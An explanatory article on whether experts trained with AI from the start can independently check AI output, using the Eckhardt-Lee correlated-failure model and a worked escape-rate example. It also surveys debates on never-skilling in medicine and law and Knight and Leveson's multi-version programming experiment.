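# Experts trained with AI from the start and the loss of an independent baseline

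## What an independent reviewer is and why correlated errors matter

Students and junior professionals increasingly learn their fields with help from AI, which explains the material, produces practice examples and does part of the work in their first jobs. Many of these people will later check AI output. People who learned a field with AI help from the beginning form an *AI-taught cohort*, while those who learned it before such help existed form a *pre-AI cohort*. How well an AI-taught cohort can check AI depends on how much its members know and on whether they make mistakes on the same cases as the AI.

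Suppose a newly trained radiologist read most of her practice scans with software that marked suspicious areas but tended to miss small nodules behind the heart. For years, she saw scans with these nodules come back unmarked. She now signs off reports drafted by a similar AI system. One report describes a chest as clear, although there is a nodule behind the heart. She carefully examines the scan herself and agrees with the report. A biopsy a year later supplies the *ground truth*, the correct answer as established by something other than the judges being compared. The same thing could happen to a lawyer who learned to read contracts from AI summaries that regularly left out one type of indemnity clause.

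The radiologist may be an excellent reviewer on most scans, but she and the AI make *correlated errors*, meaning they are wrong on the same cases more often than you would expect from their separate error rates.

### Two uses of a human baseline

An *independent baseline* is human judgement formed without AI. It can serve as a check on AI output, because agreement between a person and a machine is better evidence that the output is correct when the machine had no part in forming the person's view. Researchers also need a baseline to measure how AI affects people's abilities, by comparing AI users with people whom AI has not affected or with a record of what the same users could do before they used it.

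Colonoscopy shows how a reference group helps. A post on the medical newsletter samirgrovermd describes doctors who adopted software that highlights possible growths during the procedure. In procedures without the software, their rate of finding adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) fell from around 28% before its introduction to 22% afterwards. Commentators have read this as a possible loss of skill. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes in the same months, but researchers could at least investigate the question because these doctors had a record from before AI. The post contrasts them with a trainee who has no such record because she performs nearly all her early colonoscopies with the software on.

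Her results with the software running would not settle the matter either. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes what a person produces with help from *unaided performance*, which is what that person can do once the help is gone, including later and on new problems. Psychologists have long distinguished performance during practice from learning that lasts. People can do well in practice and retain little, or struggle in practice and retain a lot. Fan argues that most of the available data do not measure unaided performance. Usage records from AI assistants cover millions of conversations but contain only tasks, patterns of use and outputs. Controlled trials do measure unaided ability, but in groups of about a thousand people at most.

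### The Eckhardt and Lee model

The mathematics of shared mistakes comes from software engineering. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical programs, such as those for flight control, more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output. The gain in reliability depends on the versions failing on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee worked out what happens when some inputs are harder than others in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985).

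One model of independently written software starts with a population of programmers who could all write the same program. For each input, some proportion of them would write a version that fails on it. If two programmers are picked at random and work without contact, the chance that both versions fail on a given input is that proportion squared, and the overall chance is the average of those squares across all inputs. The average of the squares is larger than the square of the average unless the proportion is the same for every input. So two programmers who never met will still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because they find the same inputs hard.

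Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two similar coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and chance decides which condition applies to both. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the results were independent, both would land tails in 25% of throws. They actually do so in 26%, the average of 0.16 and 0.36. The extra percentage point equals the variance of the difficulty, which here is the probability of tails. Low error rates therefore do not make two judges independent. Their errors are correlated if difficulty varies from case to case, and Eckhardt and Lee thought it unlikely to stay constant in most applications.

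The excess can be large. With difficulty rates they assumed for illustration, the average version failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five versions voting together would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Under their model, reaching that rate took seventeen versions. Their paper had no field data, but John Knight and Nancy Leveson found the same pattern in programs that real teams had written separately.

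A human reviewer and an AI system come from different populations, so a single difficulty rate will not describe both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams build by different methods, where a case that is hard for one version may not be hard for another. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the same reasoning to a person and a machine looking for breast cancer on X-ray films. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, formulates it for a pair in which one party produces work and the other checks it, which is the radiologist's situation.

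The formula takes three steps. Let b(x) be the chance that the AI errs on case x, and let t(x) be the chance that the reviewer misses that error if it is there. On case x, the chance that an error gets past both is b(x) times t(x). Averaging this product over all the cases that the pair meets gives the *escape rate*, the share of all cases in which the AI errs and the reviewer fails to notice:

escape rate = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

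E[b] is the AI's average error rate and E[t] is the reviewer's average miss rate. Their product is the expected escape rate if the two err independently. The covariance, Cov(b, t), corrects that figure. It is positive when the reviewer tends to miss more errors on the cases where the AI makes more of them, negative when the reviewer tends to miss fewer on those cases, and zero when neither is true.

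### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an AI system drafts reports on two kinds of case. Ordinary cases make up 90% of the total, and the AI gets 2% of them wrong. Blind-spot cases make up the other 10%, and it gets 42% of them wrong. Its overall error rate is 6%, and 70% of its errors are in blind-spot cases. Five reviewers check its work.

| Reviewer | Misses, ordinary cases | Misses, blind-spot cases | Average miss rate | Escape rate if independent | Actual escape rate | Ratio |
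|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.0 |
| Ben | 13% | 83% | 20% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 3.1 |
| Carla | 5% | 83% | 12.8% | 0.8% | 3.6% | 4.7 |
| Dev | 25% | 10% | 23.5% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.6 |
| Ed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 1.0 |

Anna misses one error in five on every kind of case, and 1.2% of all cases go out with an undetected error. Ben has the same average miss rate, so the two would get the same mark on an exam that used the same mix of cases and spread errors evenly among them. But Ben misses 62% of the errors the AI actually makes, about three times as many as Anna, because he misses errors most often on the kinds of cases where the AI makes them. An independent reviewer would have to miss 62% of errors on every kind of case to do as badly.

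Carla is the more troubling reviewer. She is better than Anna on ordinary cases and on average, yet she lets 3.6% through. Even if she never missed another error on an ordinary case, that would fall only to 3.5%. To match Anna, she would have to cut her miss rate on blind-spot cases from 83% to about 26%. Strigini and colleagues reached a similar result with made-up figures for cancer screening, in which the reader and the machine together missed 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the machine's failures on easy cases to a tenth lowered this only to 18.7%, although nine in ten cases were easy. The same cut on difficult cases lowered it to 17.1%.

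Dev misses more errors than Anna on average, but he is good at the cases the AI gets wrong, and only 0.9% escape him. Littlewood and Miller had shown that such better-than-independent pairs are possible in theory. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on the operators of automated industrial plants, Bainbridge pointed out that firms install a control system because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check it. She called this "an impossible task". She would be right if the reviewer had to be better than the machine at everything, but in the model the reviewer only has to be right on a fair share of the cases where the machine is wrong, and someone weaker overall can do that.

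Ed approves everything, so his miss rate never varies and his covariance is zero. By the formula, he errs independently of the AI, but he catches none of its errors, so the 6% error rate is the same after his review. A reviewer needs both skill and independence, and measuring only one can make a bad reviewer look good.

The last column of the table holds the *coincident-failure ratio*, which Ghanem defines as the observed escape rate divided by the rate expected under independence. A value of 1 means independence, and a value above 1 means the AI and the reviewer fail together more often than independence predicts. The ratio can also be read as the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors divided by the miss rate on errors that someone planted without reference to the AI. For Ben this is 62% over 20%, or 3.1. Estimating the ratio for real reviewers is harder because it takes a set of cases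 with known errors.

The escape rate depends on the reviewer, the AI system and the mix of cases. If blind-spot cases doubled to 20% of the total, Anna's escape rate would rise to 2.0% and Carla's to 7.1%. Carla will look like a good reviewer if she is tested on material with few such cases.

The escape rate also doesn't count false alarms. A reviewer who rejected half of the AI's reports by tossing a coin would let errors through in only 3.0% of cases, which is better than Ben or Carla, but would also reject half of the AI's correct reports. Strigini and colleagues analyzed only missed cancers and left the trade-off with false alarms to later work. A fair comparison of reviewers has to hold the rate of false alarms roughly equal.

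### Losing skill and losing independence

Training with AI could raise the escape rate in two ways. It could raise t(x) everywhere, so that reviewers miss more errors of every kind. If Anna's miss rate rose from 20% to 30% everywhere, her escape rate would rise from 1.2% to 1.8%. Or it could leave the average miss rate unchanged but concentrate the misses in the AI's blind spot, so that Anna's errors resemble Ben's. Ordinary professional examinations are designed to catch a general loss of skill and will often miss a loss of independence. To detect that, examiners would need to know where the AI tends to go wrong and test those cases separately.

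Medical writers have three terms for how AI may harm skills. Berzin and Topol (2025), in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, use *deskilling* for the loss of a skill a person already had. *Never-skilling* is the failure to build a skill because AI did the work that would have built it. The review *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) calls a similar idea "upskilling inhibition" and traces it to trainees making too few hard decisions of their own. *Mis-skilling* is learning an AI's error as if it were correct, as the radiologist did with the nodules behind the heart.

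The mechanisms behind deskilling and never-skilling are older than the terms. Bainbridge observed that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, which would explain deskilling. She added that people develop working knowledge of a plant only by using it and getting feedback on whether it was effective, which would explain never-skilling. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She was writing in 1983 about a future risk and offered no measurements of it.

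Deskilling and never-skilling are hard to tell apart from outside. In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) notes that severe cases of either produce the same result on a single unaided test, because the doctor cannot use the knowledge. He predicts that a second test after some retraining would separate them. People usually relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, so a deskilled doctor should recover quickly, while a never-skilled doctor should learn no faster than a beginner. Nobody has yet tested this prediction on doctors who use AI. The difference matters because a refresher course might repair deskilling, whereas never-skilling would require the original training.

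Never-skilling affects experienced people as well as the young. Fan treats being a learner as relative to a domain and a time, so an experienced engineer using an unfamiliar tool is a learner again. Greengrass makes a similar point about senior doctors who see a rare presentation. An AI-taught cohort differs in degree, because its members were learners in every domain at once while AI help was available.

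The three kinds of loss affect the formula differently. Mis-skilling increases the covariance because the learner has absorbed the AI's own errors, which raises t(x) where b(x) is already high. Deskilling and never-skilling also raise t(x), but they leave the covariance unchanged if the lost skill is spread evenly across cases. Greengrass suspects that it is not, because doctors may ask for the most help with unfamiliar and ambiguous cases, which would have taught them the most. If the AI is also weakest on those cases, never-skilling produces correlated errors even if the learner has never copied a mistake. Greengrass presents the uneven demand for help as a proposition that still needs testing, and the link to AI error is a further assumption.

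*Answer-giving help* supplies the solution, while *hint-giving help* prompts the learner to find it. A learner who receives only answers has fewer chances to form a judgement that could differ from the AI's.

Organisations cannot secure independence just by hiring a reviewer from elsewhere. Ghanem describes how IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. Two firms can meet all of those conditions and still license the same AI model, so they may share its blind spots. Ghanem wrote about AI systems that build and test software, and he labels his central claim, that systems of common origin fail together in every role, a hypothesis. But the reasoning also applies to people. If an outside radiologist with no ties to the hospital department or the vendor learned from the same AI system the hospital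 uses, her errors would still be correlated with the AI's. Ghanem calls independence a property of a pair, so a reviewer can be independent of one AI system and closely correlated with another. Independence can also depend on procedure, since a reviewer who reads the AI's verdict before forming her own view loses some of it, however she was trained.

Pre-AI experts are not perfectly independent of AI systems either. Some cases are hard for everyone, which was Eckhardt and Lee's original point, and an AI system that learned from pre-AI experts' work may have inherited some of their blind spots. A coincident-failure ratio above 1 in an AI-taught reviewer therefore does not prove that AI teaching caused it. Researchers need to compare that ratio with the one for pre-AI reviewers on the same cases with the same AI, which they can measure only while enough people who trained without AI are still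 working.

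## The view that learning with AI from the start removes the human check

Some doctors, educators and judges fear that once a whole profession has learned its work with AI, none of its members will be able to check AI. They think today's experts can catch AI's mistakes because those experts trained before AI arrived. Ke, Liu and colleagues made this case for medicine in *AI-induced never-skilling in medical education* (2026), a *Nature Medicine* Perspective, which is a type of article that sets out a position and does not report new data.

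The term never-skilling is slightly older than Ke and colleagues' paper. In August 2025 Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin published a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on how to supervise trainees who use AI. According to Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*, they warned of deskilling, mis-skilling and never-skilling, and proposed a routine for supervisors called DEFT-AI (diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and recommendation for AI engagement). Berzin and Topol defined the same three terms in *The Lancet* that October. Ke and colleagues focused on never-skilling and proposed how it might happen.

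### Three processes and false proficiency

*Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) describes three processes through which never-skilling most likely happens. One is *competency acquisition failure*, in which AI supplies the answers, so the student never has to develop clinical reasoning. Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist at Stanford, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon at Johns Hopkins, gave an example in the *Guardian*, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026). When a supervisor asked for possible diagnoses, trainees used to struggle, give an incomplete list and learn from what they had left out, sometimes with embarrassment. Now they can ask OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, and get an almost perfect list that includes conditions they had never considered. The new list is better, but trainees don't find out which conditions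 they would have missed.

Another process is a failure of calibration, in which learners don't know when to trust the AI and when to check its output by other means. The problem is partly circular, since learners need some knowledge of the field to recognise where the AI is weak. Calibration matters because reviewers have limited time. In the worked example above, a reviewer who could closely examine only one report in ten could look at 70% of the AI's errors if she knew where its blind spot was, but would look at about 10% if she picked the reports at random.

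Calibration also includes how accurately reviewers judge their own checking. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on software that drafts clinical notes, describes an exercise in which trainees rate how thoroughly they caught the errors in a note, then compare that rating with the number they actually caught. A trainee who caught half the errors but thought she had caught nearly all of them would sign off on notes she should have reread.

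Ke and colleagues call the remaining process *metacognitive erosion*. Metacognition is the supervision of one's own thinking, and Greengrass divides it into monitoring and control. Monitoring includes feeling unsure or sensing that the evidence is thin. Control is how the person responds, such as by verifying a finding or postponing a decision. Someone whose monitoring has weakened may fail to correct an error she has the knowledge to fix, because nothing prompted her to look.

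Good results can hide these processes. According to OnlineMedEd, a medical education company, Ke and colleagues introduced the term *false proficiency* for AI-assisted performance that looks competent but collapses without the AI. If one student reasons her way to a correct diagnosis and another copies the same diagnosis from an AI, a teacher who marks only the diagnosis will give them the same grade. The commentary *AI In Dental Education* blames the training programme for this. A school that lets students advance while their results depend on AI causes the problem, however diligent the students are.

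Testing a doctor without AI is fair even if she will always have it at work, because she has to judge the AI's answers. Asking the same system again will often bring back the same error. A different AI system could help if its weaknesses were different. Otherwise she has to rely on her unaided ability, and false proficiency conceals how weak that ability is.

### From the first attempt to the last teacher

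The argument that this removes the human check has five steps, and the evidence becomes thinner along the way.

This view starts from the claim that judgement forms through attempts and corrected mistakes. This is its best supported step, but the support comes mostly from the psychology of practice and retention described above, not from studies of trainees who use AI.

The next claim is that AI deprives trainees of practice. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) raises the concern that if AI produces the initial list of diagnoses every time, trainees move "from creating to comparing" and never practise making a list. Widespread use of AI is well documented. Bajaj and Sakran cite internal data showing that about two thirds of American doctors use OpenEvidence. In a LexisNexis survey of nearly 900 UK lawyers, described in Legal Cheek's *Research suggests AI is impacting junior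 lawyers’ judgement* (2026), 58% said AI tools helped them work faster. Neither figure measures how many attempts trainees skip. A junior might write her own outline before asking the AI, and some juniors in the survey reported moving on to complex work sooner because AI had saved them time. The claim that AI removes enough practice to stop a skill from forming is therefore an inference.

The trainee then uses the AI's answer as the frame for the problem instead of testing it. Solicitors Journal's *The illusion of competence in the age of AI* describes a junior lawyer's note on a limitation defence, which is the argument that a claimant sued too late. The note was clear and confident, but it relied on cases whose facts differed from the client's in a way that mattered. The junior would probably have seen this by reading the cases, but had instead built the note by refining an AI draft through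 repeated prompts. The same article mentions *Cork v Smith*, in which a junior at the law firm Pinsent Masons relied on a statutory rule that AI had made up. Anyone can catch an invented rule by looking up the statute, but catching the fault in the limitation note requires skill in distinguishing one case from another, which the junior had not practised.

VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?* reports on an experiment in reading mammograms. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. Experience clearly helped people resist a bad suggestion. But beginners have always known less, and the experiment compared doctors at different career stages, not doctors trained with and without AI. It therefore cannot show whether beginners taught with AI would stay at 20% after twenty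 years of practice. Experts trained before AI don't look like a safe check either, since even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right in these cases.

The rest of the argument is almost entirely inference. On this view, an AI-taught reviewer can neither produce an alternative to the AI's answer nor see that one is needed. A reviewer who can't work out the right diagnosis but feels uneasy about the AI's version can still send the case to a colleague. If she also feels no unease, she will approve the AI's diagnosis. Trials of students' unaided performance give some evidence of whether she could produce an alternative, but less evidence of whether she would notice the need for one. Mis-skilling would make both failings worse.

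The last step in the argument is that the teachers who trained before AI retire, leaving nobody who would notice the loss. They will certainly retire, but whether anyone would notice the loss depends on how else errors come to light. In radiology, a biopsy or the later course of the disease will expose some of the AI's mistakes, whoever trained the radiologist. Law has far fewer checks of this kind. A higher court can overrule a judgment, but if its judges learned law from similar AI systems, they may find the same bad argument convincing.

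A profession without effective reviewers would not necessarily make more mistakes. If a better AI erred in only 1% of cases, Ed, who approves everything, would let through that 1%, less than the 1.2% Anna missed when she checked the weaker system. People who hold this view could accept that and still object that, without ground truth or independent reviewers, nobody could tell whether the AI's error rate was 1% or 6%, or whether it had risen since last year.

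### Lord Sales on lawyers and judges

Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, applied the argument to law in a speech at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, reported that November by Hilborne (2026) in *Sales*. Sales said that junior lawyers learn partly through routine tasks. They read fifty cases and gradually get a sense of which ones matter, and they go through a client's documents for disclosure and learn how untidily facts emerge. In his words, "You make bad points and discover why they are bad." He warned that a firm that cuts this work may raise its productivity this year but fail to develop its people for the next ten.

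He thought judges faced the same problem, because their critical faculties will weaken if machines do their research, analysis and writing. This is deskilling, since judges already have those faculties. His main warning, which covers both kinds of loss, was that courts might insist that a human check every AI-generated judgment while removing the training that enables a human to do so. He called this "not a sustainable model". According to Legal Cheek's account of the speech, he thought a wrong answer from a machine was less dangerous than people losing the ability to know it is wrong.

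Sales suggested that parties to low-value civil disputes might agree to let AI decide them, and that AI might make first decisions in areas such as planning or welfare, subject to review by a human court. His proposals therefore need competent human reviewers.

He proposed that some lawyers train without AI. He suggested that legal education might need protected parts in which people research, analyse, draft and reason for themselves. Firms might also choose a smaller group of lawyers, an "expert cadre", and invest much more in each of them so that they can supervise AI later. The judiciary might do the same. He expected fewer lawyers overall and conceded that the result might be economically uncomfortable. The proposal would preserve an independent baseline, but firms would have to choose the cadre before anyone could see which juniors had good judgement. If they picked their most promising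 recruits, later differences between the cadre and other lawyers could reflect talent as well as training.

Training experts without AI would not solve every problem that Sales raised. The Bulgarian report *AI искове, AI съдия* includes his remark that people become more inclined to accept a machine's answers as the machine becomes more reliable, so the human reviewer may become a rubber stamp. This could happen even to a lawyer who trained in 1985 and learned everything from books.

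Other lawyers share some of these concerns. Sir Geoffrey Vos, a former Master of the Rolls (head of civil justice in England and Wales), has suggested that people may come to accept machines deciding certain disputes. Yet Legal Cheek's *Aspiring lawyers will still need to cover core law modules* (2026) reports that he told law teachers it "will be hard to train lawyers in analytical skills" when AI does much of the groundwork, although he expected that they would find solutions. In the LexisNexis survey, 72% of respondents named deep legal reasoning and argumentation as the biggest skills gap among juniors, 69% pointed to weak verification and source-checking, and only 2% thought AI strengthened learning. These are opinions rather than test results, and older lawyers may have had similar complaints about juniors before AI.

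### Acting before the evidence arrives

The main weakness of the view is that nobody has shown never-skilling in clinical trainees, as some of its proponents acknowledge. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on dividing tasks between trainees and AI, notes that Ke and colleagues offer a conceptual risk model based on signals from outside medicine. Monnerat, a deputy editor at *The Lancet*, calls never-skilling "a risk model and research agenda, not a proven phenomenon" in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*. The colonoscopy findings concern deskilling rather than never-skilling. Cottingham also mentions contrary evidence, a report that radiology residents made fewer errors after examining X-rays with AI. Grover is less cautious, writing in the newsletter post *Neverskilling* that never-skilling "certainly will happen" and that the interesting question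 is which skills it will affect.

People who hold this view have several reasons not to wait for proof. Bajaj and Sakran fear that a doctor who never learned to reason may be unable to learn it later, so waiting could do some trainees lasting harm. The harm may also be hard to see. *AI as Teammate* conjectures that never-skilling is less visible than deskilling, and Natali and colleagues (2025) describe deskilling itself as gradual and often imperceptible, with tacit knowledge among the areas it affects most.

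The pace of adoption is also a concern. According to Developments Today, Ke and colleagues want medical schools to act before they settle into habits based on poorly tested assumptions. BMJ Group's *Overreliance on AI risks eroding new and future doctors’ critical thinking* describes tools already in wide use with few institutional policies to govern them. A study that followed students from their first year to independent practice would take many years, and the pool of people trained without AI would shrink in the meantime.

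Their proposals mostly concern the order of training. Ke and colleagues would have students show that they can reason without AI, then practise finding and correcting its errors, and only then use it in clinical work under supervision. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, suggest restricting trainees' access to AI in clinical care until they have basic competence. Bajaj and Sakran would have trainees regularly work through cases without AI, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration advises pilots to switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also proposes changing what students learn. Because language models are already good at matching symptoms to familiar patterns, medical schools would spend less time on memorising patterns and more on how diseases work, so that students could judge whether an AI's diagnosis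 is physiologically plausible. This is close to Littlewood and Miller's idea of building versions by different methods.

The remedies lack direct evidence too. VietNamNet notes that no clinical trial has yet shown that any strategy prevents deskilling. An AI-free phase would also delay the benefits of AI, which Liu himself says can give students instant feedback and more cases than any single hospital could, when teachers use it well. But every doctor who trained before AI went through an AI-free phase, so medical schools know roughly what kind of doctor it produces, and they have no such record for training with AI from the first year.

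## The view that AI-taught experts will check as well as earlier ones or better

Other doctors, educators and software developers expect people who learn with AI to check its work at least as well as their teachers do. Some expect AI to give every learner more practice and feedback than a teacher can. Some think checking is becoming the main part of the job and that training should focus on it. Others doubt that earlier experts were independent of one another, since they shared textbooks, teachers and exams.

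### More cases and faster feedback

A trainee doctor learns from whichever patients come in during her shifts and from whatever comments a senior doctor has time to make. *Redesigning residency training with artificial intelligence* says that timely, objective feedback is hard to get, and warns that rising clinical demands may leave seniors fewer chances to watch trainees work. AI could ease the shortage of feedback. It can simulate a patient for the trainee to question and diagnose, point out her mistakes at once and explain them as often as she asks. According to *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Competency-Based Education in the Health Professions*, learners could practise a particular weakness on a scale that teaching sessions and conventional simulation never reached. Software could also search health records to find which kinds of case each trainee has handled, so that supervisors could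 assign her the kinds she has missed.

This could help a reviewer most with rare cases. Surgeons can finish training without seeing some catastrophic complications often enough to respond to them reliably, and *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* recommends simulation to make such exposure "intentional rather than accidental". A simulator cannot fully reproduce the pressure of a real emergency, but people who read scans or contracts lose less by practising on a screen.

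One comparison found a modest gain from practising with AI instead of a person. In *Application of AI-based virtual standardized patients in physician-patient communication training*, students spent two hours practising conversations with patients played by either an AI system or a trained person. The AI group completed 4.10 rounds on average and the other group 3.79, a difference of about 8%. After adjustment for starting ability and the number of rounds, the groups did not differ significantly. A round with the AI was apparently about as useful as a round with a person, so the advantage came from completing more rounds. *Training with AI* (2023) similarly reports that chess computers helped players improve by replacing scarce human partners, but did not teach them to exploit typically human mistakes.

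Practice can also come from the work itself. In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, a review written mainly by orthopaedic surgeons, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) argue that a doctor who must confirm or override each AI suggestion gets a little practice in diagnosis each time. They cite a study in which radiology residents who used an AI tool to score lung disease made significantly fewer errors and agreed with one another 22% more. The residents also reportedly stayed alert to the tool's mistakes. But they had the tool while they scored, so the result doesn't show how well they would do without it. Their greater agreement may not mean greater accuracy either, because residents who rely on the same tool will agree more often whether it is right or wrong.

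Employers may see benefits sooner than teachers do. In *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better*, the software developer Kent Beck estimates that AI shortens the time before a junior developer pays for herself from 24 months to 9, if managers treat the job as a chance to learn and don't simply push for output. His estimate concerns what juniors produce with AI, so a firm could reach the nine-month mark with developers who would struggle without it.

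Faster teaching may also remove work that helped teachers maintain their own judgment. *Teaching raters to see* describes a course for people who grade trainees' performance. AI could produce the example performances with little effort, but the experts had aligned their own standards by recording, labelling and arguing over the examples.

### Checking as the job

Oettl and colleagues expect doctors to spend more of their time managing and validating AI systems. They compare the change to the arrival of calculators, which they say freed mathematicians to work on harder problems. Some radiologists already notice the shift. Physicians interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* described a growing expectation that they would supervise AI systems, interpret their output and help evaluate them. If supervising AI is the job, a trainee who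 spends years writing reports from scratch is practising the wrong task.

Using a calculator is a weak comparison for reviewing an AI system's work. A calculator almost never gets the arithmetic wrong, so nobody needs to redo the sum, and a rough estimate catches most typing mistakes. An AI system that drafts diagnoses makes errors of its own, which the reviewer has to find. Oettl and colleagues accept that this takes deep medical knowledge and an understanding of how models fail. They even rank never-skilling as a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling, so their view is closer to that of Ke and colleagues than their title suggests.

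Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, use the neutral term "restructuring" for a shift in a doctor's core competence from memorising facts to validating AI output and adapting it to the patient. They say the same doctor can undergo restructuring, never-skilling and mis-skilling in different tasks, and that the evidence for all of this is at an early stage. They also cite a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone did better than the doctors with or without it. Using a good but fallible adviser well seems to be a separate skill, which the doctors in the trial may have lacked.

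Recent experiments give a reason to train that skill directly. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks relevant to overseeing AI. They found considerable room for people and models to correct each other. But with the kinds of AI assistance they tried, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy went up. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result on 122 items about which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two leading answers made people more accurate on the 46 items the AI had right but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 it had wrong, which are the items where a reviewer matters most.

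Both studies tested help at the moment of judgement, and neither shows what years of training in validation would do. Such training might include stating one's own diagnosis before opening the AI's. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* recommends this for residents, along with independent diagnosis. Ghanem says a reviewer must be able to do the task without help and must maintain that ability through scheduled practice. He treats training in validation as an addition to training in production that cannot replace it.

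### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The remaining argument is that if earlier experts also shared blind spots, an AI-taught cohort would lose less independence than its critics fear. The classic evidence is an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether programs that people write separately also fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986).

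Knight and Leveson gave the same specification for a simple anti-missile system to students in advanced computer science classes at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar data, work out whether fifteen conditions held and decide whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other, but let them consult any books. The students debugged their programs on fifteen sample inputs and their own tests, and each program then had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Each program got a different set of 200 tests, so that acceptance testing would not filter out the same mistakes from all of them.

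Twenty-seven programs passed, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran each on the same million random inputs and compared its results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong. Six programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of inputs.

However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, ten times the roughly 126 expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed. Knight and Leveson's test statistic, which measures the gap between the observed and expected counts in standard deviations, was 100.51, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

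Some of the shared bugs seem to come from gaps in the programmers' education. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles. In exact arithmetic the two comparisons agree, but the cosines of two small angles can be so close that a computer with limited precision treats them as equal. Knight and Leveson attributed this mistake to a poor understanding of numerical analysis. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers remembered to check for only one of the two.

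Knight and Leveson's experiment could not show how much of the overlap in the programmers' failures came from similar schooling, because it did not compare similarly trained programmers with differently trained ones. The programmers had all studied mathematics and computer science, but those who already held degrees had taken them in subjects as varied as astronomy, biology and management science. The shared bugs appeared on both campuses, which were 3,000 miles apart, and a participant with more than ten years of professional experience had failures that overlapped with those of a student who had none. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem might be harder for everyone, and noted that the programmers named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult.

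In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson explain that many of the cases where programs failed together came from bugs that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the programs, but happened to affect the same inputs. The cosine mistake, which four programs shared, made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. A false belief that a reviewer shares with the AI may therefore do less damage than it seems.

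Their critics, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, blamed the result on casual programming and said more disciplined teams would do better. Knight and Leveson answered that a group led by David Eckhardt at NASA had since tested twenty programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one the critics favoured, and had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

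The same data give some support to the view that AI-taught reviewers will be good enough. When Knight and Leveson had programs vote in groups of three, the groups failed on about 40 inputs in a million, against an average of 700 for a single program. The published failure rates imply that if the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about one in a million. Voting still removed well over 90% of failures. A profession whose members share many blind spots can likewise catch most errors by having several people check the same work.

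### Ghanem's reply

Ghanem grants that human reviewers share a background too, but replies that the covariance in the escape-rate formula is between the reviewer and the producer of the work. If every radiologist in a country learned from one textbook and overlooked the same rare fracture, a second radiologist would add little protection against that mistake. Any of them could still check an AI system that recognized the fracture but made other mistakes.

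He expects people and models to differ in this way because different processes formed them, with different data and objectives. As evidence he cites research on images subtly altered to fool a classifier. Such images often fool other classifiers of similar design, but they measurably influence people only under severe time limits, and even then much less than they influence classifiers. These deliberate attacks differ considerably from ordinary mistakes in a legal memo. People and models can also find the same cases difficult for reasons unrelated to training. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that breast lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

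His reply depends on the reviewer and the model having been trained separately, which becomes less true once the AI teaches the reviewer. She learns from its explanations and corrections. If it also generates her practice cases, they will include only the complications it can produce, and she may learn to treat cases as routine when it does. Ghanem describes shared origins between models as a matter of degree, and this seems reasonable for a person and a model too. The overlap is small for a student who asked a chatbot a few questions in her first year and large for someone who learned mostly from the system she now reviews.

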